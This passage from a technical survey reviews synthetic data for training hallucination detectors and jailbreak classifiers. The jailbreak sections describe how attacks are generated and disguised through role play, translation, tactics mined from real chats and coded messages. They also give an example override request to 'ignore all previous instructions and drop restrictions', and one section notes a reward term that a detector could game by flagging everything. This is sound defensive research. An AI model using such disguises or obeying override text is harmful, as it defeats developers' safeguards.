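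One of their two procedures starts from a claim. Applied to the museum answer, it works like this:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. The largest exhibit is a lifeboat, and the lifeboat saved 41 people in 1911.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the rescue, these could be "The Marion reached a sinking ferry in the storm of 1911" and "The Marion brought all 41 people on the ferry ashore."
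3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence left out. Before keeping one, it checks that the remaining sentence of the pair, together with the other facts, does not imply the missing fact.
5. A program pairs the documents with the full claim and with shorter versions of it.

Leaving out the sentence about the storm of 1911 gives these labels:

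| Document | Full claim | "The largest exhibit is a lifeboat" |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported |
| Without the storm of 1911 | Unsupported | Supported |

To get both rows right, a detector has to check each fact, and to check the rescue it has to combine two sentences.

The other procedure starts from a human-written document, which makes the source text more realistic. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. A program then deletes the source sentences one at a time, and a model checks whether each fact in the summary still follows from the remaining text. In the museum passage, deleting the sentence about the Marion removes the answer's support, but deleting the one about Sundays does not. Many of the labels depend on the model's judgement as well as on how the example was built.

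Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each procedure and agreed on the correct labels. The automatic labels matched theirs 80% of the time for the procedure that starts from claims and 78% for the other. Individual annotators matched 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the examples are hard for people too. For example, one claim said that a woman lived with and later married a man in a Scottish village, but the document only mentioned the couple living there after the wedding.

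The team trained a 770-million-parameter model on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that people had checked against documents and labelled. Nearly all the claims were natural model output. The small model's balanced accuracy was 0.747, compared with 0.753 for GPT-4 and 0.704 for AlignScore, the best earlier specialised detector. Checking the whole benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the small model.

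This study includes the ablation that the Granite Guardian paper lacks. The same model scored 0.599 when trained on the ANLI examples alone, and above 0.71 when either half of the synthetic data was added. More human-written pairs would not have closed the gap, since a model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples scored only 0.614.

Part of that gain, however, comes from scoring every model at a fixed threshold of 0.5. When Tang and colleagues used validation data to choose the best threshold for each dataset, the model with ANLI alone reached 0.691 and the full model 0.751, so the contribution of the synthetic data shrank from 15 points to 6. Much of the benefit of the synthetic data was therefore that it made the fixed threshold work better on this kind of text. This is valuable to a developer who has no labelled examples for setting a threshold, and less so to one who does.

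*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these synthetic claims were simpler than natural ones, based on how many connections between people or things in the document a reader has to follow to verify a claim. One connection was enough for 71% of the claims Tang's team generated from documents. In RAGTruth, a set of natural model answers, the figure was 43% to 51%, depending on the task.

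Their generator therefore chooses the connections before writing a claim. GPT-4o turns a document into a graph of the things it mentions and the relations between them. In the museum passage, one chain links the rope factory to the museum, the museum to the Marion, and the Marion to the 41 people. A program selects a chain of three or four relations, and GPT-4o writes a claim that uses all of them, such as "A museum in a former rope factory has as its largest exhibit a lifeboat that saved 41 people." For the unsupported version, GPT-4o removes one relation from the document, perhaps by changing "saved 41 people in a storm" to "went out in a storm". The edit determines the label, and no model checks whether the document still supports the claim, so a failed edit leaves a wrong label in the data.

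The team made 2,068 examples this way and another 14,646 from multi-step question-answering datasets, then added them to the MiniCheck data. On LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven datasets, a DeBERTa model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.741 to 0.772, compared with 0.759 for GPT-4o. These results use a threshold tuned for each dataset. The team ran each experiment once, so small differences may be due to chance.

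In the ablation, removing both new sets lowered the DeBERTa model's score by 3.1 points and two other models' scores by 1.9 and 1.3. Nearly a third of the DeBERTa drop came from one dataset of CNN summaries, where the score fell by 10 points. Removing only one of the two sets lowered DeBERTa's score by 0.5 points or less, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from each.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether detectors use all the evidence. They took claims that need several sentences of support and deleted one of those sentences from the document. Their DeBERTa model accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it with the shortened one in 34% of cases, compared with 27% for the same model trained on the MiniCheck data. In the other two-thirds, it got at least one of the two judgments wrong, even though its synthetic training examples were designed to teach this contrast.

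### Labelling natural errors with a larger model

TrueTeacher takes the opposite approach, using natural errors and predicted labels. Gekhman's team trained five T5 models of different sizes to write short summaries and had all five summarise the same news articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Using weak and strong summarisers gives a variety of mistakes. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, and 14% of the largest one's. This produced 1.4 million examples. Specialists checked 100 of them and found that 89% of the labels were correct.

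Adding these examples to ANLI raised the AUC of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model from 0.827 to 0.878 on the five summarisation datasets of the TRUE benchmark. FLAN-PaLM, the teacher model, scored 0.849 and is about 50 times larger. The team suggests T5 did better because it was trained on a large number of examples of one task, with the kind of text used in the test.

In the comparison with 100,000 examples per method, only TrueTeacher's data improved the model on both the familiar articles and the BBC ones. Falsesum, another of the methods, replaces phrases in human-written summaries with other phrases from the article or with invented ones. The two methods scored almost the same on familiar articles, at 0.878 and 0.879. On BBC articles, TrueTeacher scored 0.860 and Falsesum 0.754, compared with 0.850 for ANLI alone.

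Gekhman and colleagues then separated two possible reasons, the more natural text and the more accurate labels.

| Text | Labels | AUC on TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum's edits | Falsesum's | 0.808 |
| Falsesum's edits | FLAN-PaLM's | 0.853 |
| Natural summaries | Made as inaccurate as Falsesum's | 0.855 |
| Natural summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 0.864 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement. For developers who already have a collection of edited errors, the cheapest step is therefore to have a strong model relabel it.

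The method also needs no language-specific rules. Training on a multilingual version of the data, with 25,000 examples each in English, French, Spanish and German, improved detection in 35 of 45 languages compared with training on human-written pairs and their translations.

### Adding error locations and explanations

Most of these detectors return only a score. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted one that also marks the faulty sentences, explains the fault and writes a correction. Their pipeline, the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, combines several of the methods above. One model wrote summarization, logic and mathematics tasks about 4,500 Wikipedia documents, and another, Qwen3-32B, answered the tasks.

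The pipeline then altered the examples by adding or removing information in the source, changing a detail in a summary, or corrupting one step in a chain of reasoning. In some summaries it replaced an exact figure with a vague one, for example changing 3,900 people to "nearly 4,000". Liu and colleagues regard this as plausible but not strictly faithful, which is a tougher standard than many readers would apply. Two language models and two existing detectors, one of them a version of MiniCheck, judged the labels together. Qwen3-32B then added the location of each error and a chain of reasoning explaining the verdict. About a third of the dataset's 18,453 examples are hallucinated.

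The detector, HDM-4B-RL, has four billion parameters and learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote several reports on each example, and training made the higher-scoring reports more likely. The score was

R = R_format + 0.5 R_detection + 0.5 R_location.

R_format rewards a report that has all the required fields, and R_detection rewards a correct verdict. R_location measures how well the marked sentences match the hallucinated ones, but it does not penalize marking correct sentences, so a model could earn the full R_location reward by marking the entire answer. No term depends on whether the explanation is correct.

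Training raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 for detection, averaged over seven datasets, from 0.767 to 0.796. Lynx, a specialised detector twice the size, scored 0.772, and OpenAI's o4-mini, using only a prompt, scored 0.826. The largest gain was 9 points on HaluEval, whose hallucinations also come from a generator. The gain on RAGTruth was 7 points, and scores on two of the seven datasets fell slightly.

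The evidence on the other abilities is thinner. Liu and colleagues tested them on 285 summaries, all of which contained hallucinations, so the test could not measure false alarms. HDM-4B-RL scored 59% for locating the errors, against 65% for the much larger Qwen3-32B with the same prompt, and about half of the passages it marked were not exact quotations from the summary. Its corrected summaries scored higher than the originals on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the source. The team did not score the explanations. The comparison also does not include the untrained four-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown how much the synthetic data contributed to these abilities.

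### Which baseline the gains refer to

A synthetic dataset can look useful in comparison with either a prompt or other training data. The table below groups the main results by these two comparisons. The measures differ between rows, so only the two scores within a cell are comparable.

| Synthetic data | Against a prompted model | Against human-written training data |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Not measured | 0.824 against 0.820 |
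| Zhang and colleagues | 0.762 against 0.608 | Not measured |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.938 against 0.613, on generated errors | Not measured |
| MiniCheck | 0.747 against 0.753 | 0.747 against 0.599 |
| FactCG | 0.772 against 0.759 | Not measured |
| TrueTeacher | 0.878 against 0.849 | 0.878 against 0.827 |
| Hallucination Diagnosis Generator | 0.796 against 0.767 | Not measured |

The human-written data in the right-hand column is always ANLI, which contains no chatbot answers. MiniCheck and TrueTeacher therefore show that synthetic data adds a good deal to human-written data that doesn't match the task. None of the comparisons includes a detector trained on human-labelled chatbot errors, which a developer would have to pay for if they didn't use synthetic data.

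The prompted models in the middle column (GPT-4, GPT-4o and FLAN-PaLM) all have stronger successors, so a small detector that matched GPT-4 in 2024 may now be well behind the best prompted model, though it would still be far cheaper to run.

Scores on the shared benchmarks also depend heavily on the test procedure. FactCG's DeBERTa model had a balanced accuracy of 0.826 on RAGTruth when its developers tested it sentence by sentence, with a threshold tuned on validation data. Liu and colleagues ran the same detector with its default settings on 900 complete RAGTruth answers, and it scored 0.527, little better than guessing. Their figures imply that it caught 43 of the 160 hallucinated answers and flagged 159 of the 740 correct ones. The MiniCheck model's score fell from 0.785 to 0.546. HHEM, a Vectara detector with only 110 million parameters, had the best macro-F1 on those 900 answers, at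 0.737. It caught 83 of the hallucinated answers and flagged 53 of the correct ones.

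## Generating jailbreak attempts and harmless look-alikes

Whether a request counts as harmful depends on what the developer has decided to forbid, so a jailbreak classifier has no equivalent of the source text that a hallucination detector can check an answer against. Developers therefore start from a written policy and have a generator produce examples of requests that violate it. They also need hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look like violations.

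### From a policy to labelled examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first generation of the Anthropic classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a list of restricted and permitted categories in plain language. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025), for example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The team turns the list into training data in four steps:

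1. A language model writes requests for every category. The team uses a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write many of the harmful examples.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests.
3. Another model reads the results and discards any refusals that the generator produced anyway.
4. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these transformations.

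For example, a hypothetical company sells a mystery game called Midnight at the Mill. Its chatbot may explain the rules but must not reveal the culprit.

| Category | Generated request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted: naming the culprit | Who did it in Midnight at the Mill? | Positive |
| Permitted: rules of the game | Can the culprit lie when another player asks a question? | Acceptable |
| Permitted: endings of other mysteries | Who took the diamond in *The Moonstone*? | Acceptable |
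| Permitted: unrelated subjects | Which flour should I buy from the mill? | Acceptable |

Suppose the generator writes 50 requests for the restricted category. The company keeps each one in English and translates it into four other languages, then puts every version into three styles (plain, paraphrased and role play). That gives 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 positive examples without anyone labelling them individually. They still contain only 50 different ideas, because the transformations change only the form of a request.

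The permitted requests have to go through the same transformations. If only the positives appeared as role play, the classifier could learn to flag all role play. Sharma's team transformed both kinds. Each transformation must also preserve the meaning, or the label will be wrong. A French translation that renders "spoiler" as the car part is no longer a request for an ending, but it would still be labelled positive.

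The policy Anthropic uses for chemical weapons restricts information on acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of permitted categories is much longer and has three groups: harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking; harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money; and harmless requests on other subjects, such as how to make a sandwich. The second group is permitted because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, leaving other harmful requests to Claude's own training.

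The last group includes some odd entries, such as "Purification of natural gas", "Increasing concentration when working" and "Developing release systems for a computer program". Purification, concentration and release systems all appear in the restricted half of the policy, so the team probably chose them to keep the classifier from relying on single words.

The training data also contains a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers supplied by outside contractors. Models generated the harmful examples.

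### Training on requests and unfinished answers

The team trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The input classifier receives each request inside a fixed prompt that describes its task, and predicts the words of its verdict as a language model would. It also learns to flag any attempt to agree on a code with the chatbot, whatever the coded message contains, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded reply. A puzzle fan who teaches the chatbot a homemade cipher would therefore probably be blocked.

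The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The training label, however, applies to the answer as a whole. For an answer of T tokens with label y, the training penalty is

total loss = λ · L_text + Σ loss(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T,

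where p_k is the estimate after k tokens and loss(y, p) is the usual penalty for a single prediction. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the model from drifting too far from normal language, and λ sets its weight.

At the start of training, p_k is simply the score s_k that the classifier gives at token k. By three-quarters of the way through, it has become the highest score so far. In between, the team blends the two:

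p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k), with ω rising from 0 to 1.

The running maximum matches how the system behaves in use, where one high score ends the answer and later low scores cannot restore it. Take a harmless answer of four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If each token is penalized for its own score, the total penalty is about 2.7. With the running maximum, the 0.9 also counts for the two tokens after it, and the penalty rises to about 7.0. This trains the classifier to avoid isolated false alarms. Starting training with the maximum would make it unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights.

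One difficulty remains. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. The label for the whole answer then pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in their small first-stage classifier, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations. They weighted the penalty at each token by

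w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the score before its conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is 1. A token with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. In a harmful answer, the harmless opening hardly matters, while in a harmless answer a confident false alarm costs a great deal. The probe stopped more jailbreaks with both the weighting and the averaging than with either alone.

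Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers trained from the plain pre-trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than those trained from versions with further training as a chatbot. IBM found the opposite for Granite Guardian. The breadth of the policies may explain the difference. Granite Guardian covers general categories such as violence and profanity, where what a chatbot has already learned about harm is useful. Anthropic's classifier must flag chemical weapons but let requests about ordinary explosives pass, so a model that already treats all explosives as forbidden has to unlearn that.

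### The automated test

To test the trained classifiers, Sharma's team took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them in thousands of ways. The disguises combined techniques from published research and Anthropic's own testing with text transformations such as translation. The team kept only prompts that got a harmful answer out of the helpful-only model. An attempt counted as successful if the answer was not a refusal, addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only model's answers.

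Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the input and output classifiers added. The team also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, with a prompt in place of training. Adding more examples to the prompt helped, but even with 32 examples from the same synthetic data, it did worse than the trained classifiers, which started from the smaller Haiku model.

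A classifier could do well on such a test by memorising the disguises in its training data. To check for this, the team set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from training, including some entirely new jailbreaks. The 95% result probably covers more than these attempts. The paper describes the attempts behind it as held out, but according to Anthropic's announcement, the test had 10,000 prompts.

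The result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise a familiar kind of request when it is disguised in new ways. It is weaker evidence of how well they would perform against real attackers, because Anthropic generated all the attempts automatically from ten questions, and the team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of the test jailbreaks as possible within a limit on false positives. Real attackers can also change their approach after each failure, which a fixed test set does not measure.

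Blocking an answer also helps little if the user has already read the harmful part. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, Sharma and colleagues cut off each flagged answer at the token that triggered the output classifier. The visible part was already harmful in 117 cases (1.17%).

The team then tested larger classifiers, more training data and more transformations. Each generally raised recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The experiments on transformations used a quarter of the training text, which suggests that the gain came from greater variety rather than volume.

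Input classifiers had lower recall on the unfamiliar attempts than on familiar ones, though the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attempts. The team suggests two reasons for this. The new transformations changed the prompts, which the output classifier never sees. Some of the new jailbreaks also garbled the chatbot's answers, which may have made them look more suspicious. The input classifier is therefore the better test of whether training on transformed data prepares a model for new transformations.

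More synthetic data does not help every kind of classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available conversations and found that using more did not improve it. A probe has far fewer adjustable weights than a full language model, so it can learn less from additional examples.

### How harmless examples raise recall

Harmless training examples should reduce false positives. They can also help a classifier catch more jailbreaks, because developers set the threshold according to how many false positives they will accept, and can lower it when there are fewer.

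In the mystery-game example, suppose the company accepts ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless questions. Forty of those questions ask about the endings of other mysteries, and a classifier trained without such examples gives them scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90. To flag only ten of them, the company has to set the threshold at 0.875, which also lets through a disguised request for the culprit that scores 0.70. After training on questions about other mysteries' endings, the classifier scores the forty questions below 0.30. The company can then lower the threshold to 0.50 and catch the disguised request, which still scores 0.70.

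Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifier without the synthetic examples of permitted categories, keeping the contractors' harmless examples in both versions. According to the paper, including the synthetic examples "improves robustness by over 40%". This is a large effect whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, which the wording leaves unclear. If the classifier caught 50% of the jailbreaks without these examples, a relative gain of 40% would bring it to 70%, and a gain of 40 percentage points would bring it to 90%.

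The experiment shows that adding synthetic harmless examples to a pool of human-written ones helps a great deal. A likely reason is that contractors writing ordinary requests rarely come close to the boundary of a policy on chemical weapons. The experiment has no corresponding comparison for harmful examples because there is no human-labelled pool of them to use as a baseline.

In a follow-up, the team removed one of the three permitted groups at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, though the effect was clearer on the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. Harmful requests about other subjects help because, without them, a classifier for chemical weapons could learn to recognise harmful requests in general and would flag the counterfeiter's request too.

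A written list still leaves gaps. The input and output classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Sharma's team attributes the difference to the classifiers' limited ability to handle difficult chemistry, and supports this with the finding that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions while detecting the same share of jailbreaks. The list may also contribute, since most of its chemistry is domestic, industrial or taught in high school. A bigger model would be the remedy for the first problem and more categories for the second. Cunningham and colleagues, whose improved classifiers use data from the same kind of pipeline, list synthetic data aimed at the decision boundary as future work.

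### Disguising harmless requests too

Anthropic has not released its training data. The best-known public counterpart is the training set for *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an older classifier from the Allen Institute for AI that judges whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. About 87% of the set's 86,759 examples are synthetic. IBM's later recipe for Granite Guardian closely resembles WildGuard's and uses the same four top-level categories of harm and the same ten kinds of harmless look-alike from XSTest.

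The team disguised requests with WildTeaming, a method that starts from real conversations. A moderation tool picks out potentially harmful requests in two large public collections of chats. GPT-4 then separates what each user wanted from the tactics the user tried. The generator takes a plain request, draws between two and seven of these tactics at random, and rewrites the request to use them. Because the tactics came from real users, they depend less on what the researchers could think of.

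The generator rewrote harmless requests in the same way:

| Generated prompts in WildGuard's training data | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Disguised | 15,778 | 15,750 |

The disguised prompts are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. A classifier that flagged every elaborate role play would therefore be wrong about half the time, so it has to work out what the user is asking for. Most of the direct prompts in this data are harmful, whereas most plain requests in ordinary traffic are harmless.

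WildJailbreak, a related dataset, also contains harmful and harmless requests, both direct and disguised. Rao's team used 250 harmful and 250 harmless disguised prompts from it to test existing classifiers. The open classifiers did reasonably well on direct prompts but badly on disguised ones, and fell well behind GPT-4 on both. WildGuard matched or beat GPT-4, with a lead of up to 3.9% on disguised prompts, even though GPT-4 had written or labelled much of its training data. But the comparison favours WildGuard, because WildTeaming produced the disguises in both the test prompts and WildGuard's training data.

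Rao and colleagues removed one data source at a time to measure its contribution. Removing the disguised prompts lowered F1 on disguised test prompts by more than 8 points. Removing the real users' prompts lowered F1 on ToxicChat, the set of real queries that IBM also used, by about 10 points, even though they make up only 2.2% of the training data (944 harmful and 944 harmless examples). A moderation tool labelled these prompts, so the benefit came from natural text rather than from human judgement. For a developer with a large synthetic dataset, a couple of thousand prompts from real users may therefore help more than another round of generation, if the classifier will face similar users.

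### Disagreement over disguises with harmless content

Developers disagree about how to label a disguised request with harmless content. WildGuard's training data treats it as acceptable because the label depends on what the user wants. Granite Guardian flags it as a jailbreak, as in IBM's bad-doctor example. Anthropic's policy allows most such requests but forbids agreeing on a code, even for innocent messages.

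Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, argue that WildGuard's test set wrongly labels one harmless prompt as a jailbreak. The prompt asks for advice on translating a historical novel for a class assignment, but wraps the request in a long role play that tells the chatbot to override all previous requests. Someone who defines jailbreaks by technique would keep the label, since the prompt plainly tries to replace the chatbot's instructions.

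People find these cases hard to label even when given a definition. The three annotators for WildGuard's test set reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful. Generated labels hide this disagreement because the generator's instructions determine each label in advance. Pooling public datasets is also risky, since a classifier that combined data labeled under WildGuard's and IBM's definitions would be trained on near-identical prompts with opposite labels.

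### Matched pairs from 74 generators

In a more recent project, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) generate each positive example together with its own look-alike. Their paper, *SingGuard-NSFA*, describes a family of classifiers from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group that protect AI agents. Because agents can run code and use tools, a successful attack can delete files as well as produce bad text. NSFA stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". Jailbreaks and prompt injection form one of five risk domains for requests, alongside cyberattacks, theft of information, dangerous operations and waste of computing resources. This taxonomy treats an attack technique as a risk in itself, whatever the attacker's goal.

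The five domains divide into 160 specific risks. The team gave each risk's definition to 74 open language models, for up to 11,840 combinations of risk and model. Each model wrote pairs of similarly worded requests, one risky and one harmless. In one example, the risky request tells the agent to ignore all its previous instructions and drop its restrictions. The harmless one asks the agent to ignore the user's previous question because the user wants to change the subject. Both contain "ignore" and "previous", so a classifier has to tell them apart by whose words the agent is supposed to ignore.

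In a second round, the team used the risky examples as patterns for further pairs. It then translated everything into Chinese and each example into one of 131 other languages. Two larger models checked the labels during this process. This left 935,405 requests, of which 54% were harmless, and 274,034 examples of agents' responses.

SingGuard has two modes. In one, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes several seconds. In the other, a small classifier for each domain reads the model's internal representation of the text and answers in about 50 milliseconds. To train these small classifiers, the team allows up to three negatives for each positive. It takes the look-alikes for that domain first, up to the number of positives, and fills the remaining places equally from positives of other domains and from other harmless examples. For jailbreaks and prompt injection,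 the result is:

| Training examples for the jailbreak and injection domain | Number |
|---|---|
| Positives | 106,265 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 88,400 |
| Positives from other risk domains | 99,724 |
| Other harmless examples | 115,197 |

SingGuard's three kinds of harmless examples correspond roughly to Anthropic's three permitted groups, although the two teams arrived at them differently. One important difference is that SingGuard has no equivalent of Anthropic's pool of ordinary requests from contractors. All of its harmless examples come from matched pairs, so even the "other" ones are look-alikes of some different attack.

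Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on 63,431 requests from a similar pipeline with new instructions, and on 3,435 requests adapted from five public sets of attacks on agents. The largest SingGuard model, with nine billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.970 on the first test, compared with 0.848 for AgentDoG1.5, the best competing classifier. On the second test, its F1 was 0.913, compared with 0.847. They warn that the first result may be inflated because they designed the risks, the training data and the test.

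The second result is also less impressive than it looks. Two-thirds of the requests in that test are positive, so flagging everything would already give an F1 of 0.805. Working back from the published precision and recall gives the false-positive rates, which tell more:

| Classifier | Recall, own test | False positives, own test | Recall, public attacks | False positives, public attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
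| SingGuard-NSFA 9B | 98.6% | 4.2% | 97.6% | 33.5% |
| AgentDoG1.5 | 90.1% | 19.6% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 61.5% | 1.5% | 67.6% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 47.7% | 0.5% | 63.0% | 39.5% |

SingGuard wrongly flags one in 24 harmless requests from its own pipeline, but one in three from other sources. The harmless requests in the second test are clearly harder, since the false-positive rates of Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard rise even more steeply. Some may also be mislabelled, because they come from collections built around attacks and seven language models voted on their labels. Still, even after training on hundreds of thousands of look-alikes, SingGuard did not reliably recognise harmless requests that other people had written. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard also have low false-positive rates on the first test, which suggests that the look-alikes in it are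 not especially deceptive.

Li and colleagues compared training on the first round of generated data, the second round and both together. Adding the second round to the first nearly doubled the number of requests but raised F1 by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on their own test, depending on model size. On the public attacks, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. For the two largest models, the second round alone did very slightly better on that test than both rounds together. At this scale, more examples from the same generators and the same list of risks make little difference.

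None of the team's ablations removes the look-alikes or reduces the number of generators, so it is unknown how much either contributes. The best evidence for the look-alikes is Anthropic's experiment, which used broad permitted categories instead of matched pairs. The best evidence for using several generators comes from Xie's team, who found that detectors trained on several generators handle unfamiliar ones better, though they studied hallucinations rather than jailbreaks.

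Another experiment comes closer to isolating the value of the synthetic data as a whole. The team froze Llama Guard 3's weights and trained SingGuard's small classifiers on top of it. F1 on the team's own test rose from 0.677 to 0.852, and recall rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. These figures imply that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to about 23%. Part of the gain may therefore come from flagging more requests of every kind, which a lower threshold would also do without new training data. An AUC for both versions would separate this effect from any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the team reports results at only one threshold.

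## Checking labels and discarding bad examples

A generated example usually gets its label from the instruction given to the generator, so the label is wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow that instruction. Developers have a model or a person check the examples and discard those that fail. Teams that measured the effect on the finished classifier found gains ranging from under one point of F1 to about five. The checks also miss many bad examples, especially when a model checks its own work.

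### How a synthetic label goes wrong

The generator sometimes refuses to write a harmful request, and a program that doesn't check the text then labels the refusal as a harmful request. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so they are easy to find, and Anthropic's pipeline uses a model to remove them.

It is harder to notice when a statement that should be false is true. A generator asked to put an error into the answer about the Harbour Museum might write that the lifeboat "rescued" 41 people instead of "saved" them. The sentence is then labelled a hallucination even though the passage supports it. Facts can also change after the generator learned them. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one type of factual error with the answer "Barcelona" to the question of where Messi is playing now, which was correct until 2021.

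A request can lose its original meaning when the generator disguises it. In the mystery-game example, the generator has to hide the question "Who did it?" in a role play. It might write a scene in which a retired detective explains how culprits give themselves away. Nobody in the scene asks who did it, but the prompt keeps the original request's label.

Examples labelled acceptable can be wrong too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that answers assumed to be correct may contain unintended hallucinations. This was the main fault in the rewrites by Zhang's team, where nearly half of the "faithful" replies contained a hallucination.

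### A generator that checks its own errors

HAD is a family of hallucination detectors from Peking University, Alibaba and Fudan University. Xu and colleagues defined 11 types of error, such as contradicting the source, leaving out a necessary detail or inventing a person. Their definition of hallucination is broad enough to include ignoring a length limit and needlessly repeating a phrase.

For each type of error, the team took 10,000 items with correct answers from public datasets of questions, summaries, stories, dialogues and mathematics. They gave GPT-4o the definition of the error, three examples and the correct answer, and told it to introduce one error of that type, change nothing else and mark the words it altered. GPT-4o wrote five versions for each item.

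GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria. For every type, the marked words must contain an error and the rest of the answer must not. Other criteria depend on the type. For example, a reader must be able to refute a contradiction of the source using the source alone. The pass rate was 82.3%, which left 90,088 hallucinated examples. Since 11 types with 10,000 items each make 110,000 items, the team seems to have kept one version per item. If so, the pass rate may be the share of items for which at least one of five attempts succeeded, and GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt could be lower.

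The training set has 90,172 examples, with about two hallucinated ones for every correct one. The main detector, HAD-14B, has 14 billion parameters and outputs the type of error, its location and a correction.

| Test set | Measure | HAD-14B | GPT-4o with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest (the team's own) | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.631 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Accuracy | 0.823 | 0.736 |
| HaluEval, questions | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.863 |
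| HaluEval, summaries | Accuracy | 0.814 | 0.714 |
| HaluEval, general requests | Accuracy | 0.799 | 0.813 |
| FactCHD | F1 | 0.668 | 0.519 |
| FaithBench | Balanced accuracy | 0.519 | 0.563 |

HAD-14B's lead is largest on HADTest, whose errors came from the same pipeline as the training data. It falls behind on general requests and on FaithBench, the two sets here made up of answers that models wrote normally. A version that gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of the error type scored higher on FaithBench, at 0.577.

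To build HADTest, members of the team checked 1,240 generated examples, spread evenly over tasks and error types, against the same written criteria, with two people judging each example. 66.4% passed, and the two readers agreed on 80.6%. If a pass required both readers' approval, both rejected about 14% of the examples and they disagreed on the other 19%. The sample seems to come from the data that GPT-4o had already approved, in which case about a third of the approved examples failed human review. Some of the failed examples still have the correct yes-or-no label, because an answer that contains two errors, or an error of the wrong type, is still hallucinated.

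GPT-4o's instructions may explain part of the gap. It is told that the text is "a task output containing an error" and then asked whether the error meets the criteria, which is a leading question. GPT-4o also does both the writing and the checking, so if it mistook a true statement for a false one when writing it, it will probably make the same mistake when checking it. The labels can be applied loosely. In one of the paper's own illustrations, the user asks about "Imposter Syndrome", the answer correctly describes "Imposters Syndrome", and the label is "contradiction with input content", though most readers would call the difference a typo.

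Chen and colleagues show that a model can agree with itself much more often than with human labels, which makes self-agreement a poor check on label accuracy. They had a commercial language model judge answers to questions with long source documents, and 74.9% of its verdicts matched the human labels. A second judge, apparently the same model with three worked examples added to its prompt, matched 93.0% of the first judge's verdicts but only 73.8% of the human labels.

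Xu's team also tested whether the filter improved the detector. They trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered examples, and its macro-F1 over the error types was 0.757, compared with 0.763 for HAD-14B. The filter may have helped slightly or not at all. A difference this small is hard to interpret, particularly because the paper's detailed breakdown for HAD-14B on the same test averages 0.669 instead of 0.763.

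### What wrong labels do to the threshold

If the wrong labels are random, there is a formula for their effect. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied labels that flip with a probability depending only on the true class. Let η(x) be the true probability that a text x is positive, a the share of positives mislabelled as negative, and b the share of negatives mislabelled as positive. A text can get the label 1 in two ways. Either it is positive and keeps its label, with probability (1 − a)η(x), or it is negative and gets the wrong one, with probability b(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

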